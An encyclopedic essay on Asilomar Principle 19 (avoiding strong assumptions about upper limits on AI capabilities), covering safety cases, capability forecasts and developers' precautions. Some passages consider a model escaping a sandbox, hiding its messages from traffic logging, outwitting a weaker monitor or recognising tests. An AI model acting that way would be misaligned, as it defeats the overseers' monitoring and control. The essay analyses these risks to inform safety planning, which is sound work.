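# Capability caution and the anticipation of unforeseen AI risks

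## The Asilomar principle and how it was written

Capability caution is the nineteenth of the 23 guidelines in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). It concerns what people who build or govern artificial intelligence may take for granted about how capable the technology can become. The Institute, a non-profit organisation founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. It drew up the list around a conference in January 2017 and named it after the venue, the Asilomar Conference Grounds on the Californian coast. (The list in Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, is a different one, from a later conference at the same place.)

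Safety work starts from a list of things that could go wrong, and beliefs about what a system cannot do shorten that list. Engineers who are sure that a program will never write a working computer virus will not spend money guarding against one. If they are wrong, nobody will be watching for the harm. Most of the argument over capability caution is about how far people should go in preparing for harms that neither past experience nor current tests have revealed.

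### The wording

The principle is that, since there is no consensus on the matter, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The Institute did not define a strong assumption or say whose consensus would count. The advice is conditional, because the only reason given for it is that people disagree. If researchers came to agree on a limit, with good grounds, that reason would no longer apply. The principle also makes no claim about where the limits lie. Someone who suspects that AI will stall next year can endorse it, as long as they hold the suspicion loosely.

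The Institute sorted the principles into three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues", the first of which is capability caution. No. 20 is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it with matching care and resources. Under No. 21, people should plan for and mitigate risks in proportion to their "expected impact", especially catastrophic or existential risks (an existential risk threatens humanity's survival or long-term future). No. 22 would put strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves at a runaway pace. Under No. 23, people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity.

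Unlike the other principles here, which are mostly about what to do, No. 19 is about how to think. But the others depend on it. No. 21, for example, relies on expected impact, which usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company thinks some AI disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would kill a million people. The expected impact is a thousand deaths, which justifies a good deal of effort. Now suppose the company assumes instead that AI will never be capable of causing the disaster. The probability and expected impact both drop to zero, and the company can do nothing and still comply with No. 21.

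The group's heading is now more dated than its contents. Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that as late as 2021 researchers tended to expect civilisation-changing AI to be decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. Häggström argues that people should drop the label "long-term" because it can cause confusion when leading experts think such AI may arrive this decade.

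### How the Institute drafted the list

The conference was a sequel to one that the Institute had organised in Puerto Rico in 2015, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders spoke at the second meeting. Molecular biologists had also met at Asilomar, in 1975, to agree safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from one organism into another. Scientists still cite that meeting as a model of a profession regulating itself.

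*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the principles were drafted over several rounds. The institute's staff first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how society should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, simplified, and reduced the list to a draft set of principles. Then they surveyed the people due to attend the conference, who proposed changes and additions, and brought a heavily revised list to California. There, small groups discussed the principles and wrote detailed comments, which led to some new principles and to competing versions of several others. At the end, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of each principle and kept the 23 that at least 90% supported.

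Sources disagree about how many people attended the meeting. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, put the attendance at almost 1000, and Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, at over 1000. Other accounts give just over 100. The smaller figure seems right for an invitation-only meeting that lasted two and a half days and worked in small groups. The larger one may come from confusing attendees with signatories, since more than 1000 AI researchers signed the published list in its first six weeks.

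Each principle needed the support of at least 90% of attendees, so eleven objectors in a room of 100 could block one. The wording of No. 19 therefore had to be acceptable both to people who expected machines to surpass humans and to most of those who thought this a fantasy, and "avoid strong assumptions" is about what one would expect under that rule. At least 90% of attendees also formally agreed that there was no consensus. The Institute's account gives neither the vote for each principle nor the text of rejected versions, so it does not show whether No. 19 was originally bolder.

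Paula Boddington, a philosopher who reviewed the list in the 2017 book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, saw this as a general weakness. Groups sometimes reach consensus by using abstract words that hide their disagreements. Boddington would have liked to know where the source reports and the attendees seriously differed, because clearly stated minority opinions are useful for debate. Boddington also suggested phrasing some principles as questions. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part, was more relaxed about vagueness. Speaking to the technology site Gizmodo about the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", Aguirre hoped people would interpret it in many ways, as long as developers were actively thinking about the consequences of their tools.

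Boddington seems to have been right about hidden disagreement, at least for No. 19. When the Institute interviewed researchers about the principle, they agreed with it for largely unrelated reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wanted to prepare for the worst case, while Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be.

Rehbein (2018), in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, criticizes the voting rule more harshly, arguing that the high bar for inclusion also makes it harder for critics to be heard, since any restriction that a tenth of the room dislikes is left out. Rehbein's example is No. 18, under which nations should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons but may go on building the weapons. Rehbein would reverse the rule and require 90% support before anyone may use a dangerous technology. It is hard to imagine the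 same people signing a document based on that rule.

The counter on the Institute's page stands at 5720 signatures. These are weak evidence of support for capability caution in particular, because people sign the whole list or none of it. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) did not object to No. 19 but refused to sign because the list did not require developers to disclose what their advanced systems are for and how they work.

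### The Institute's stronger gloss

In February 2017, a month after publishing the list, the Institute ran *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), an article on No. 19 in a weekly series on the principles. Conn wrote that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can someday achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits", and that for now "anything is possible and we need to plan accordingly".

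Conn's gloss that "there are no upper limits" is stronger than the text of Principle 19. If you decline to assume that an unfamiliar lake is shallow, you will test the depth before diving in, but if you assume that it is bottomless, you will never bother to drop an anchor. Both attitudes are cautious, but they lead to different behaviour, and only the first is in Principle 19. Taken literally, the gloss breaks the principle it explains, because it is itself a strong assumption about upper limits. A charitable reading is that Conn meant it as a rule for planning rather than a belief about the world. In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the risks of future technology, also remarks that the principle as stated "goes both ways" and counts equally against assuming that the limits are very high.

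Other early readers made the principle's claim stronger in the same way. Hibbard took Nos. 19 and 20 to describe the "unlimited potential" of AI to transform life on Earth. Gizmodo first paraphrased No. 19 fairly, as advice against grand proclamations about AI's maximum potential, but then restated it as a rule that we should never underestimate artificial superintelligence. People who learn of the principle second-hand are quite likely to encounter one of these versions, and to accept or reject a claim that the attendees never voted on.

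### How little commentary it has received

Although it has thousands of signatures, No. 19 has attracted very little direct discussion. Boddington's review discusses the five research principles together, each of Nos. 6 to 18 separately, and only one of the five principles on longer-term issues, No. 23. Garbowski (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, reprints all 23 and objects that many of their terms have no clear definition, citing "beneficial" and "common good" as examples, but does not comment separately on No. 19. Blue and Hogan also find many of the principles vague, citing Nos. 1, 3, 4, 12 and 14 as examples. They report that the Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, quoted No. 20.

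Apart from the Institute's own article, the commentary on No. 19 by name consists of Sandberg's blog post, some passing mentions, and one paragraph by Bartosch and colleagues. Writing for the Federation of German Scientists, they criticized the principle for setting no "red lines".

The idea has spread further than the name. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, lists among its five core assumptions a "no human ceiling assumption" that AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable humans. Häggström calls it reckless to treat uncertainty as an excuse for assuming that superhuman AI is decades away or impossible. Neither passage mentions Asilomar. DeepMind's plan, like the gloss, makes a positive assumption about the future, while Häggström, like the text, only warns against making a convenient one.

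### Capabilities, ceilings and foresight

Later arguments about the principle turn on a few terms that are easy to blur together.

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform "under ideal conditions". A car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour has that capability even if its owner only drives to the shops. Someone who watched those trips would learn that the car can go at least that fast, but not its top speed. AI developers have a similar problem, and they have no manufacturer's specification to consult. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities after a system is in use, and current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a particular harmful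 capability.

An assumed ceiling is an upper limit on capability that a design or a safety argument relies on without proof. If you put up a one-metre fence because you believe your dog cannot jump higher, the fence is only as reliable as that belief. You may well be right, but you cannot tell by inspecting the fence.

Experts make this mistake too. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, the American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout caused deaths, though the number is still disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

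A foreseeable risk is a harm that a reasonable person could identify in advance from what people already know. This is the usual standard in law and the professions. A house fire is foreseeable even to someone who has never had one, so, as Sandberg notes, it is rational to buy insurance and a smoke alarm even though the house does not burn on an average day.

An unforeseen risk is a harm that the people responsible for a decision had not identified when they made it. Bartosch and colleagues adapt an example from Stephen Hawking in which conscientious people plan a hydroelectric dam. They study the effects on nature and society, move the mammals and birds' nests, and pay generous compensation to the residents who have to leave. Then they flood the valley and drown 50,000 ant colonies that nobody had thought about.

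The two terms overlap in an important way. A harm is "foreseeable" if a reasonable person could have worked it out, and "unforeseen" if the people in charge did not. Any entomologist could have told the dam builders about the ants, so that harm was arguably both. In other cases, nobody could have named the harm beforehand. A court may want to treat these cases very differently, even though the harm is done in both.

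Finally, not knowing how likely something is differs from never having thought of it, which is called unawareness. If you are wondering whether to take an umbrella, you know that it might rain, and a better forecast will help you judge the odds. Aguirre told Gizmodo a story about trusting machines with decisions that illustrates unawareness. A mudslide had blocked the road, and Aguirre sat for an hour in traffic that did not move, while Google Maps kept showing a journey time of 48 minutes. An estimate like that can allow for heavy or light traffic, but not for a mudslide if its designers never thought of one.

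A planner who lists the possible outcomes and gives them probabilities that add up to 100% leaves no probability for an outcome missing from the list. Adding a line for "something else" is more honest, but the planner still won't know how bad that outcome would be or what to do about it. More data on ordinary traffic would have made the 48-minute estimate more precise but no more accurate, because nobody had thought of the hill.

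## What the principle asks of a developer

A developer could read No. 19 as any of three instructions, which differ a good deal in cost:

- Do not assert a ceiling without evidence.
- Do not let safety depend on a ceiling.
- Design as if there were no ceiling.

Suppose a company is testing a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the internet, and its engineers believe the model is too poor a hacker to escape. If the principle only forbids asserting a ceiling on the model's abilities without evidence, they must cut that claim from their report until they have tested it, but need not change anything else. If the principle requires that safety not depend on the ceiling, they can still believe the model won't escape, but they must ensure that an escape would do little damage. They might remove passwords and customer data from neighbouring machines, record all network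 traffic, and give someone on duty the power to stop the test. If the principle requires them to design as if there were no ceiling, they must assume the model can get through any barrier they know how to build. Recording the traffic won't help then, because a model that capable could presumably hide its messages.

A rule about assertions does little for safety. Engineers can rely on a limit they have never stated, and unstated limits are probably more dangerous because nobody thinks to check them.

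A developer who assumes that an AI's abilities have no limit has no basis for choosing between safeguards, because all of them would fail. People who say they design this way usually have a very high but finite level of ability in mind, and it would help if they said what it was. Roman Yampolskiy's advice to prepare for a maximally capable AI is an example, and the case for it depends on the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating an AI's abilities.

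The rule about dependence is the only one left, and it also seems to fit the text best. In engineering, an assumption is something a design relies on, whether or not anyone states it.

### The reasons people gave

The researchers Conn interviewed in 2017 all accepted the principle, but most of their reasons would not change how anyone builds a system. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, and that when prediction is this hard, "it's better to play it safe". This is a good reason not to make safety depend on a forecast.

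Guruduth Banavar disliked artificial limits because he saw intelligence as the ability to process information from all possible sources to predict the future and adapt to it, which machines might well manage. Francesca Rossi, his colleague at IBM, was thinking of people and machines together, and saw no upper limit to how far AI could augment human intelligence and help people make better decisions and solve problems they currently can't.

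A developer could agree fully with Banavar and Rossi and still spend nothing on precautions. If anything, they give reasons to build faster. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle because, as a scientist, he dislikes unjustified assumptions of any sort, but he worried that it would distract people from nearer problems. Of the five people in the article, only Ermon and Yampolskiy gave a reason that would persuade a company to pay for a safeguard.

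### The most awkward possibility

Anders Sandberg turns capability caution into a general design rule in *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*. Sandberg argues that careful designers plan for the most awkward possibility rather than assume the most reassuring one. Someone who invents a cipher should not count on stupid eavesdroppers with slow computers, and someone testing a new explosive should stand as far away as possible rather than count on it being weak. In AI safety, people should not assume that the AI will be weak or that whoever builds it will be sane.

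Doubt about AI's prospects can be a reckless basis for a safety plan, even if it sounds sober. For the people who have to live with a technology, the difficult outcome is that it succeeds radically and soon. Most of us think of the pessimistic guess as the conservative one because in ordinary projects we fear that nothing will work. Someone renovating a kitchen, for example, plans for late tiles and a plumber who never turns up.

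Sandberg admits that wild dreams about AI have rarely come true. But the rule is based on how much you could lose, and a low probability excuses you only if you have good reason to think it is low, rather than just being unsure.

The same rule applies to people who hope that very capable AI will solve the safety problem for them. Sandberg suggests that problem-solving systems may turn out to be unable to keep track of more than seven things at once, however much hardware they have. A scheme in which one system monitors another could then fail because the monitor isn't capable enough. So designers should assume that AI is strong where it might attack them and weak where they want its help. They can plan for both without believing both, just as bridge engineers allow for heavier lorries and weaker steel than they expect.

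AI abilities may not all arrive together. Models could learn to hide a flaw in a program well before other models learn to find it, so AI that is still too weak to make a good watchdog could already be capable enough to need one.

### Ceilings that someone has proved

The principle's stated reason is the lack of consensus, so it does not cover proven limits. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Sorting a million items by comparing them two at a time takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. No signal travels faster than light. Developers may rely on all of these limits however capable AI becomes.

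Proved limits are seldom useful to a safety engineer. Turing's theorem rules out a program that can correctly analyze every other program, but a hacker only has to analyze one. Physical limits are too far away to help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a calculation that computing power cannot keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250, which leaves room for about 150 more doublings.

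Cryptography has examples of both proved and assumed ceilings. In a one-time pad, the sender scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never uses the key again. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about what the message says, however intelligent the eavesdropper is. Much of the encryption on the internet relies instead on the belief that certain calculations, such as factoring enormous numbers, are too hard to do, which nobody has proved. Even the proof for the pad covers only the message in transit, and a capable enough system would try to steal the key.

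### No ceiling, but no sudden jumps

A developer who stops assuming a ceiling on AI capabilities still has to finish a plan, and DeepMind's 2025 paper shows one way to do so. The paper defends its "no human ceiling" assumption on three grounds. First, AI already beats everyone at some tasks. The best chess program it cites has a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, and should score nearly 99% against the strongest player in history. Second, AI systems are becoming more general, so they should surpass humans at more tasks. Third, DeepMind looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best humans and found none.

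They conclude that people alone will not be able to supervise the most capable systems, and that AI will eventually have to do most of the intellectual work of safety research. They claim only that overseers could probably handle a moderately stronger system, not a superintelligent one. Sandberg's warning about relying on clever helpers applies to using AI for safety research.

Without a ceiling on AI capabilities, the list of things to prepare for has no end. The paper shortens it with a second assumption, "approximate continuity": general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. A modest increase in these inputs should therefore not produce an enormous leap in capabilities. Capabilities could still rise sharply within a few months if AI takes over the research, because a great deal of research effort might go in during that time.

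Because the authors assume that AI progress is continuous, their plan only has to withstand the systems that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not arbitrarily capable AI. They put off dealing with the novel dangers of superintelligence, AI that edits its own internal settings, and "goal drift", in which a system reasons its way to new concepts and ends up with different goals. They expect to see these risks coming and to have time to respond.

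In effect, the paper replaces a limit on how far AI can go with a limit on how far it can go in one step. The new limit is still an assumption, but a much better supported one. Historical studies find that very large jumps in a technology are rare, and on narrow tasks AI performance almost never leaps from chance level to above 90% in a single round of scaling. The paper says that jumps that are too large, too frequent or too general would undermine the assumption. If AI did go in one step from chatbots to making all human work obsolete, the paper says it would very likely have missed some major problem.

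The case for putting off goal drift looks weaker. The paper sets it aside partly on the grounds that AI was much worse than people at learning new things on the fly, and that existing designs limited how long a chain of reasoning could usefully get. Both are claims from 2025 about what AI cannot do, and such claims go out of date quickly in this field. The paper does state them openly, and it recommends monitoring AI's ability to learn on the fly so that developers notice when the risk becomes realistic.

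### Why an inability argument expires

Assumptions about the limits of a system's capabilities mostly affect release decisions through inability arguments, in which a developer claims that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. An inability argument may be the main part of a safety case, a type of document long used in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. Readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

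*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, describes the usual steps. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways that users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing held them back. The team then designs stand-in tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plans. The developer trains the model specifically on those tasks to make sure it isn't failing just for lack of practice. If the model still fails, the developer needs two more premises. One is that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. The other is that the red team is roughly as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the AI will be.

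Both premises concern the future, and both get weaker with time. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can become more capable after training ends. Users can give it more computing time for each answer, add tools and a scaffold (software that lets a model plan, act and check its own work), or supply assets that the testers never had, such as classified data. One new technique for using extra computing time raised a small model, Qwen3-4B, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Specialised data can have the same effect as up to a thousandfold increase in training computation.

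Goemans and colleagues call a model's absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They note that developers are turning to the narrower question of what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Testers can at least budget for the work needed to answer this question.

The people who write a safety case may not control the system it describes. Many organisations build their products on another company's model, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the supplier can update it without notice. Such an update could invalidate a hospital's safety argument even if the hospital hasn't changed its own code.

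The original result is still true of the model that was tested, with the tools it had that day. Read strictly, the rule against depending on a ceiling would forbid any argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability, since tests can provide evidence of that but can't prove it. This would stop nearly every release, including harmless ones. A more workable version would let developers rely on a tested limit for a while if they leave a margin, set conditions for retesting, and have a fallback.

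### Putting the rule into practice

Developers first list every limit they are assuming on the model's capabilities, including those that seem too obvious to mention. For example, they may be assuming that the model cannot tell when it is being tested, pass messages to its other copies, or talk a night-shift operator into anything. Next to each assumption, they note what would fail if it were wrong. Often little would, and they can move on. Where the result would be a disaster, they need a safeguard that would still help if the model exceeded the assumed limit, or at least an alarm to alert them.

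Developers also have to decide when to test again. Annual tests aren't enough, because a model can gain capabilities whenever it gets a new tool, more computing time, or further training. A model that could only read files last month and can now run programs needs retesting, even if its version number hasn't changed.

A safety margin covers the gains that come between tests. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolds, and for extra training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. Once developers have used up that allowance, they must write a new case. The numbers are illustrative. DeepMind's researchers say the size of a margin should depend on how predictable progress is. The more often capabilities surprise people, the wider the margin has to be, until it becomes impractical.

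Releasing a model in stages limits the harm from a mistaken ceiling. By February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had trained a model with advanced hacking abilities, in a class it calls Mythos. For about four months it gave access only to a few partners who were strengthening their cyber-defences, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. (Amodei was answering a critic and had good reason to stress the company's sacrifice.) In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

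Releasing a model in stages loses sales and also leaves more of its abilities undiscovered. DeepMind's researchers count on ordinary users to find abilities that the company has missed, and a few careful partners will find fewer than millions of strangers would. The sensible compromise is to widen access in steps small enough that the company can cope with whatever users discover at each one.

A developer can correct for a risk it did not foresee only if it can reverse its decisions. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy permanently. Other obstacles are less obvious. Customers who have rebuilt their business around a model will resist losing it, and switching the model off does not recover private data that has already leaked.

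### An assistant that cannot finish a day's work

A company might sell a programming assistant with wide access to its customers' servers. In its safety case, the company might argue that a serious break-in would take a skilled person several days, and that the assistant cannot finish tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day. It would then conclude that the assistant cannot carry out a serious break-in, so nobody needs to watch it closely.

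METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures this sort of limit. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how many hours a human expert would need, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the assistant ran on that model, the horizon would need about 0.7 of a doubling to go from five hours to eight. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the company could expect its ceiling to last between four and five months from the model's release.

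Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. If the company switched its assistant to the new model, its safety case no longer applied from that day. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, METR's updated figures showed the leading models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, with that length doubling every 3.6 months.

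The estimates are also very rough. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test Opus 4.6 properly, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, warns that such measurements are becoming harder to make. Although a customer choosing a model will look at the middle of the range, a developer whose safety depends on the model's capabilities staying below a limit should look at the top, which is well over a working week.

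The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate. With errors of that size, the company would need a measured horizon of under an hour and a half before it could be confident that the true one was under eight. (Shorter tasks are easier to measure, so in practice it would probably do better than this.)

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the danger began at 30-minute tasks, a company that felt safe because its model could manage only 3-minute tasks would have had almost no margin.

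The word "cannot" is also too strong, because a model with a five-hour horizon usually fails at day-long tasks but may sometimes succeed. If it succeeds one time in ten, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success, and running a program twenty times costs little money. A user could also split the day's work into eight pieces and give them to the model one at a time.

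Suppose the company applies the rule by writing down the ceiling and asking what would fail if the assistant could do a day's work. It finds serious weaknesses, since the assistant holds permanent passwords to customers' databases and nobody reads the logs. So the company issues passwords that expire after each job, requires a person to approve changes to live systems, and pays someone to read the logs. These precautions are worth having whether the assistant's horizon is five hours or fifty.

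The company also retests whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or lets the assistant think for longer. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a five-hour horizon will reach eight hours in about two and a half months. That leaves too little time to wait, so the company tightens access now, before any test shows that the assistant has crossed the threshold. New customers start with an assistant that can read their files but not change them, and the company can return everyone to that setting at once.

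The company would repeat its mistake if it based its safety case on a new ceiling for the assistant's abilities without going through the whole exercise again. It will be tempted to do so. Faisal reports that no model in METR's update met the standard on work that calls for judgement, so the company could rewrite the safety case to say that the assistant lacks the judgement for a break-in.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

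Developers can also act before they train a model. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next one. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

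Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect the weights from theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued that companies now need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

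The essay announced several other measures. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were good enough, and had restricted its own employees' access to one model while testing continued. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside the company with much the same access as employees.

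As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The aim is to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to investor pressure and competition with other companies. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

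These measures fit the rule about dependence quite well. Better protection for the weights is useful whatever the next model can do, and Anthropic did not wait for a test to show that the model was dangerous. But a voluntary delay binds nobody. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company would have been busy with later stages of training at that point in its cycle anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, although the embedded evaluators might be able to.

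The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the measures would delay dangerous capabilities. In its model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones them by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei expects this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, whereas in the forecasters' model the field loses only about a twentieth of the six weeks. Amodei is talking about Anthropic's own schedule, though, and the forecasters about when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay does give Anthropic six more weeks to secure that particular model.

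Lifland's group expects more from the waiting period. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are all medians of very wide ranges. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years.

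## How assumptions about the limits of AI have fared

Capability caution is worth its cost only if people are bad at predicting what AI won't be able to do, because otherwise developers could rely on experts' judgment and spend the money on something else. Experts have been badly wrong about what machines couldn't do, but others have been just as wrong in promising breakthroughs that came decades late.

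### Four things that machines supposedly could not do

In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. He thought that chess at that level required general intelligence, so a program good enough to win might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second.

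In the summer of 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. Go players have roughly 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's prediction.

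In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would struggle with. They argued that computers follow rules, and that it was hard to imagine anyone writing down all the rules a driver uses. Six years later, Google revealed that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes driverless vehicles as having reached "mass-scale deployment".

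In a more recent example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on a podcast in January 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it, however powerful the model became. He reasoned that no text explains this. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered such questions easily.

Most of these people had sensible reasons, some of which have held up. Go programs never got far by trying every move, and nobody ever wrote out the rules for a left turn. But each reason ruled out only one way of doing the task. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to recognise which moves were worth considering, and engineers trained cars on examples of driving. Hofstadter made the opposite mistake by assuming that only the human way of playing chess could work.

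LeCun's case is the least clear-cut. His prediction about the table failed, but his broader worry that text is a poor guide to the physical world has held up better. Stanford HAI reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. But AI is getting better at physical tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a general-purpose model controlling robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube.

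### Limits in the architecture

Arguments about the limits of AI look stronger when they rest on how a system works than when they rest on how hard a task seems. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the ones before it. The philosopher Seth Lazar has given two reasons why, before reasoning models arrived, one could plausibly argue that this design limited in principle what language models could do.

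The model did the same amount of computation for every token, so it used no more on a word that committed it to one of two opposite conclusions than on a choice between "a" and "the". It also always built on what it had already written, and didn't tend to go back and correct its mistakes.

LeCun put a version of the second problem into a formula in talks in 2023. He assumed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that the model can never get back in. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is acceptable is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for one of 10,000, so such a model could never do a long piece of work.

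The arithmetic is correct, but it describes real models only if their errors are independent and permanent. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed one way for models to correct their errors. Reasoning models like o1 learn through reinforcement learning to spend extra tokens working on a problem before they answer. They can detect a mistake, return to where they made it and try another approach, and they can write more when the problem is harder. They still produce one token at a time. Lazar thinks this approach substantially weakens both obstacles but does not expect unlimited returns from it.

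A transformer, the standard design for language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it must answer. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, if some widely held conjectures about computation are true, such a model cannot solve certain problems when it has to answer immediately. They also showed that it can solve many more if it first writes down intermediate steps, which is how developers got past the limit.

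In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a one-layer neural network cannot tell whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots if each of its detectors covers only part of the picture. The theorem still holds, so an engineer in 1969 could safely have relied on it. Minsky and Papert also gave their "intuitive judgment" that research on networks with more layers would be sterile. Relying on that judgment would have been a mistake, because today's language models all have many layers.

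### What forecasters expected

A forecasting tournament tests experts more fairly than a collection of their worst predictions does, because the organisers set the questions before anyone knows the answers.

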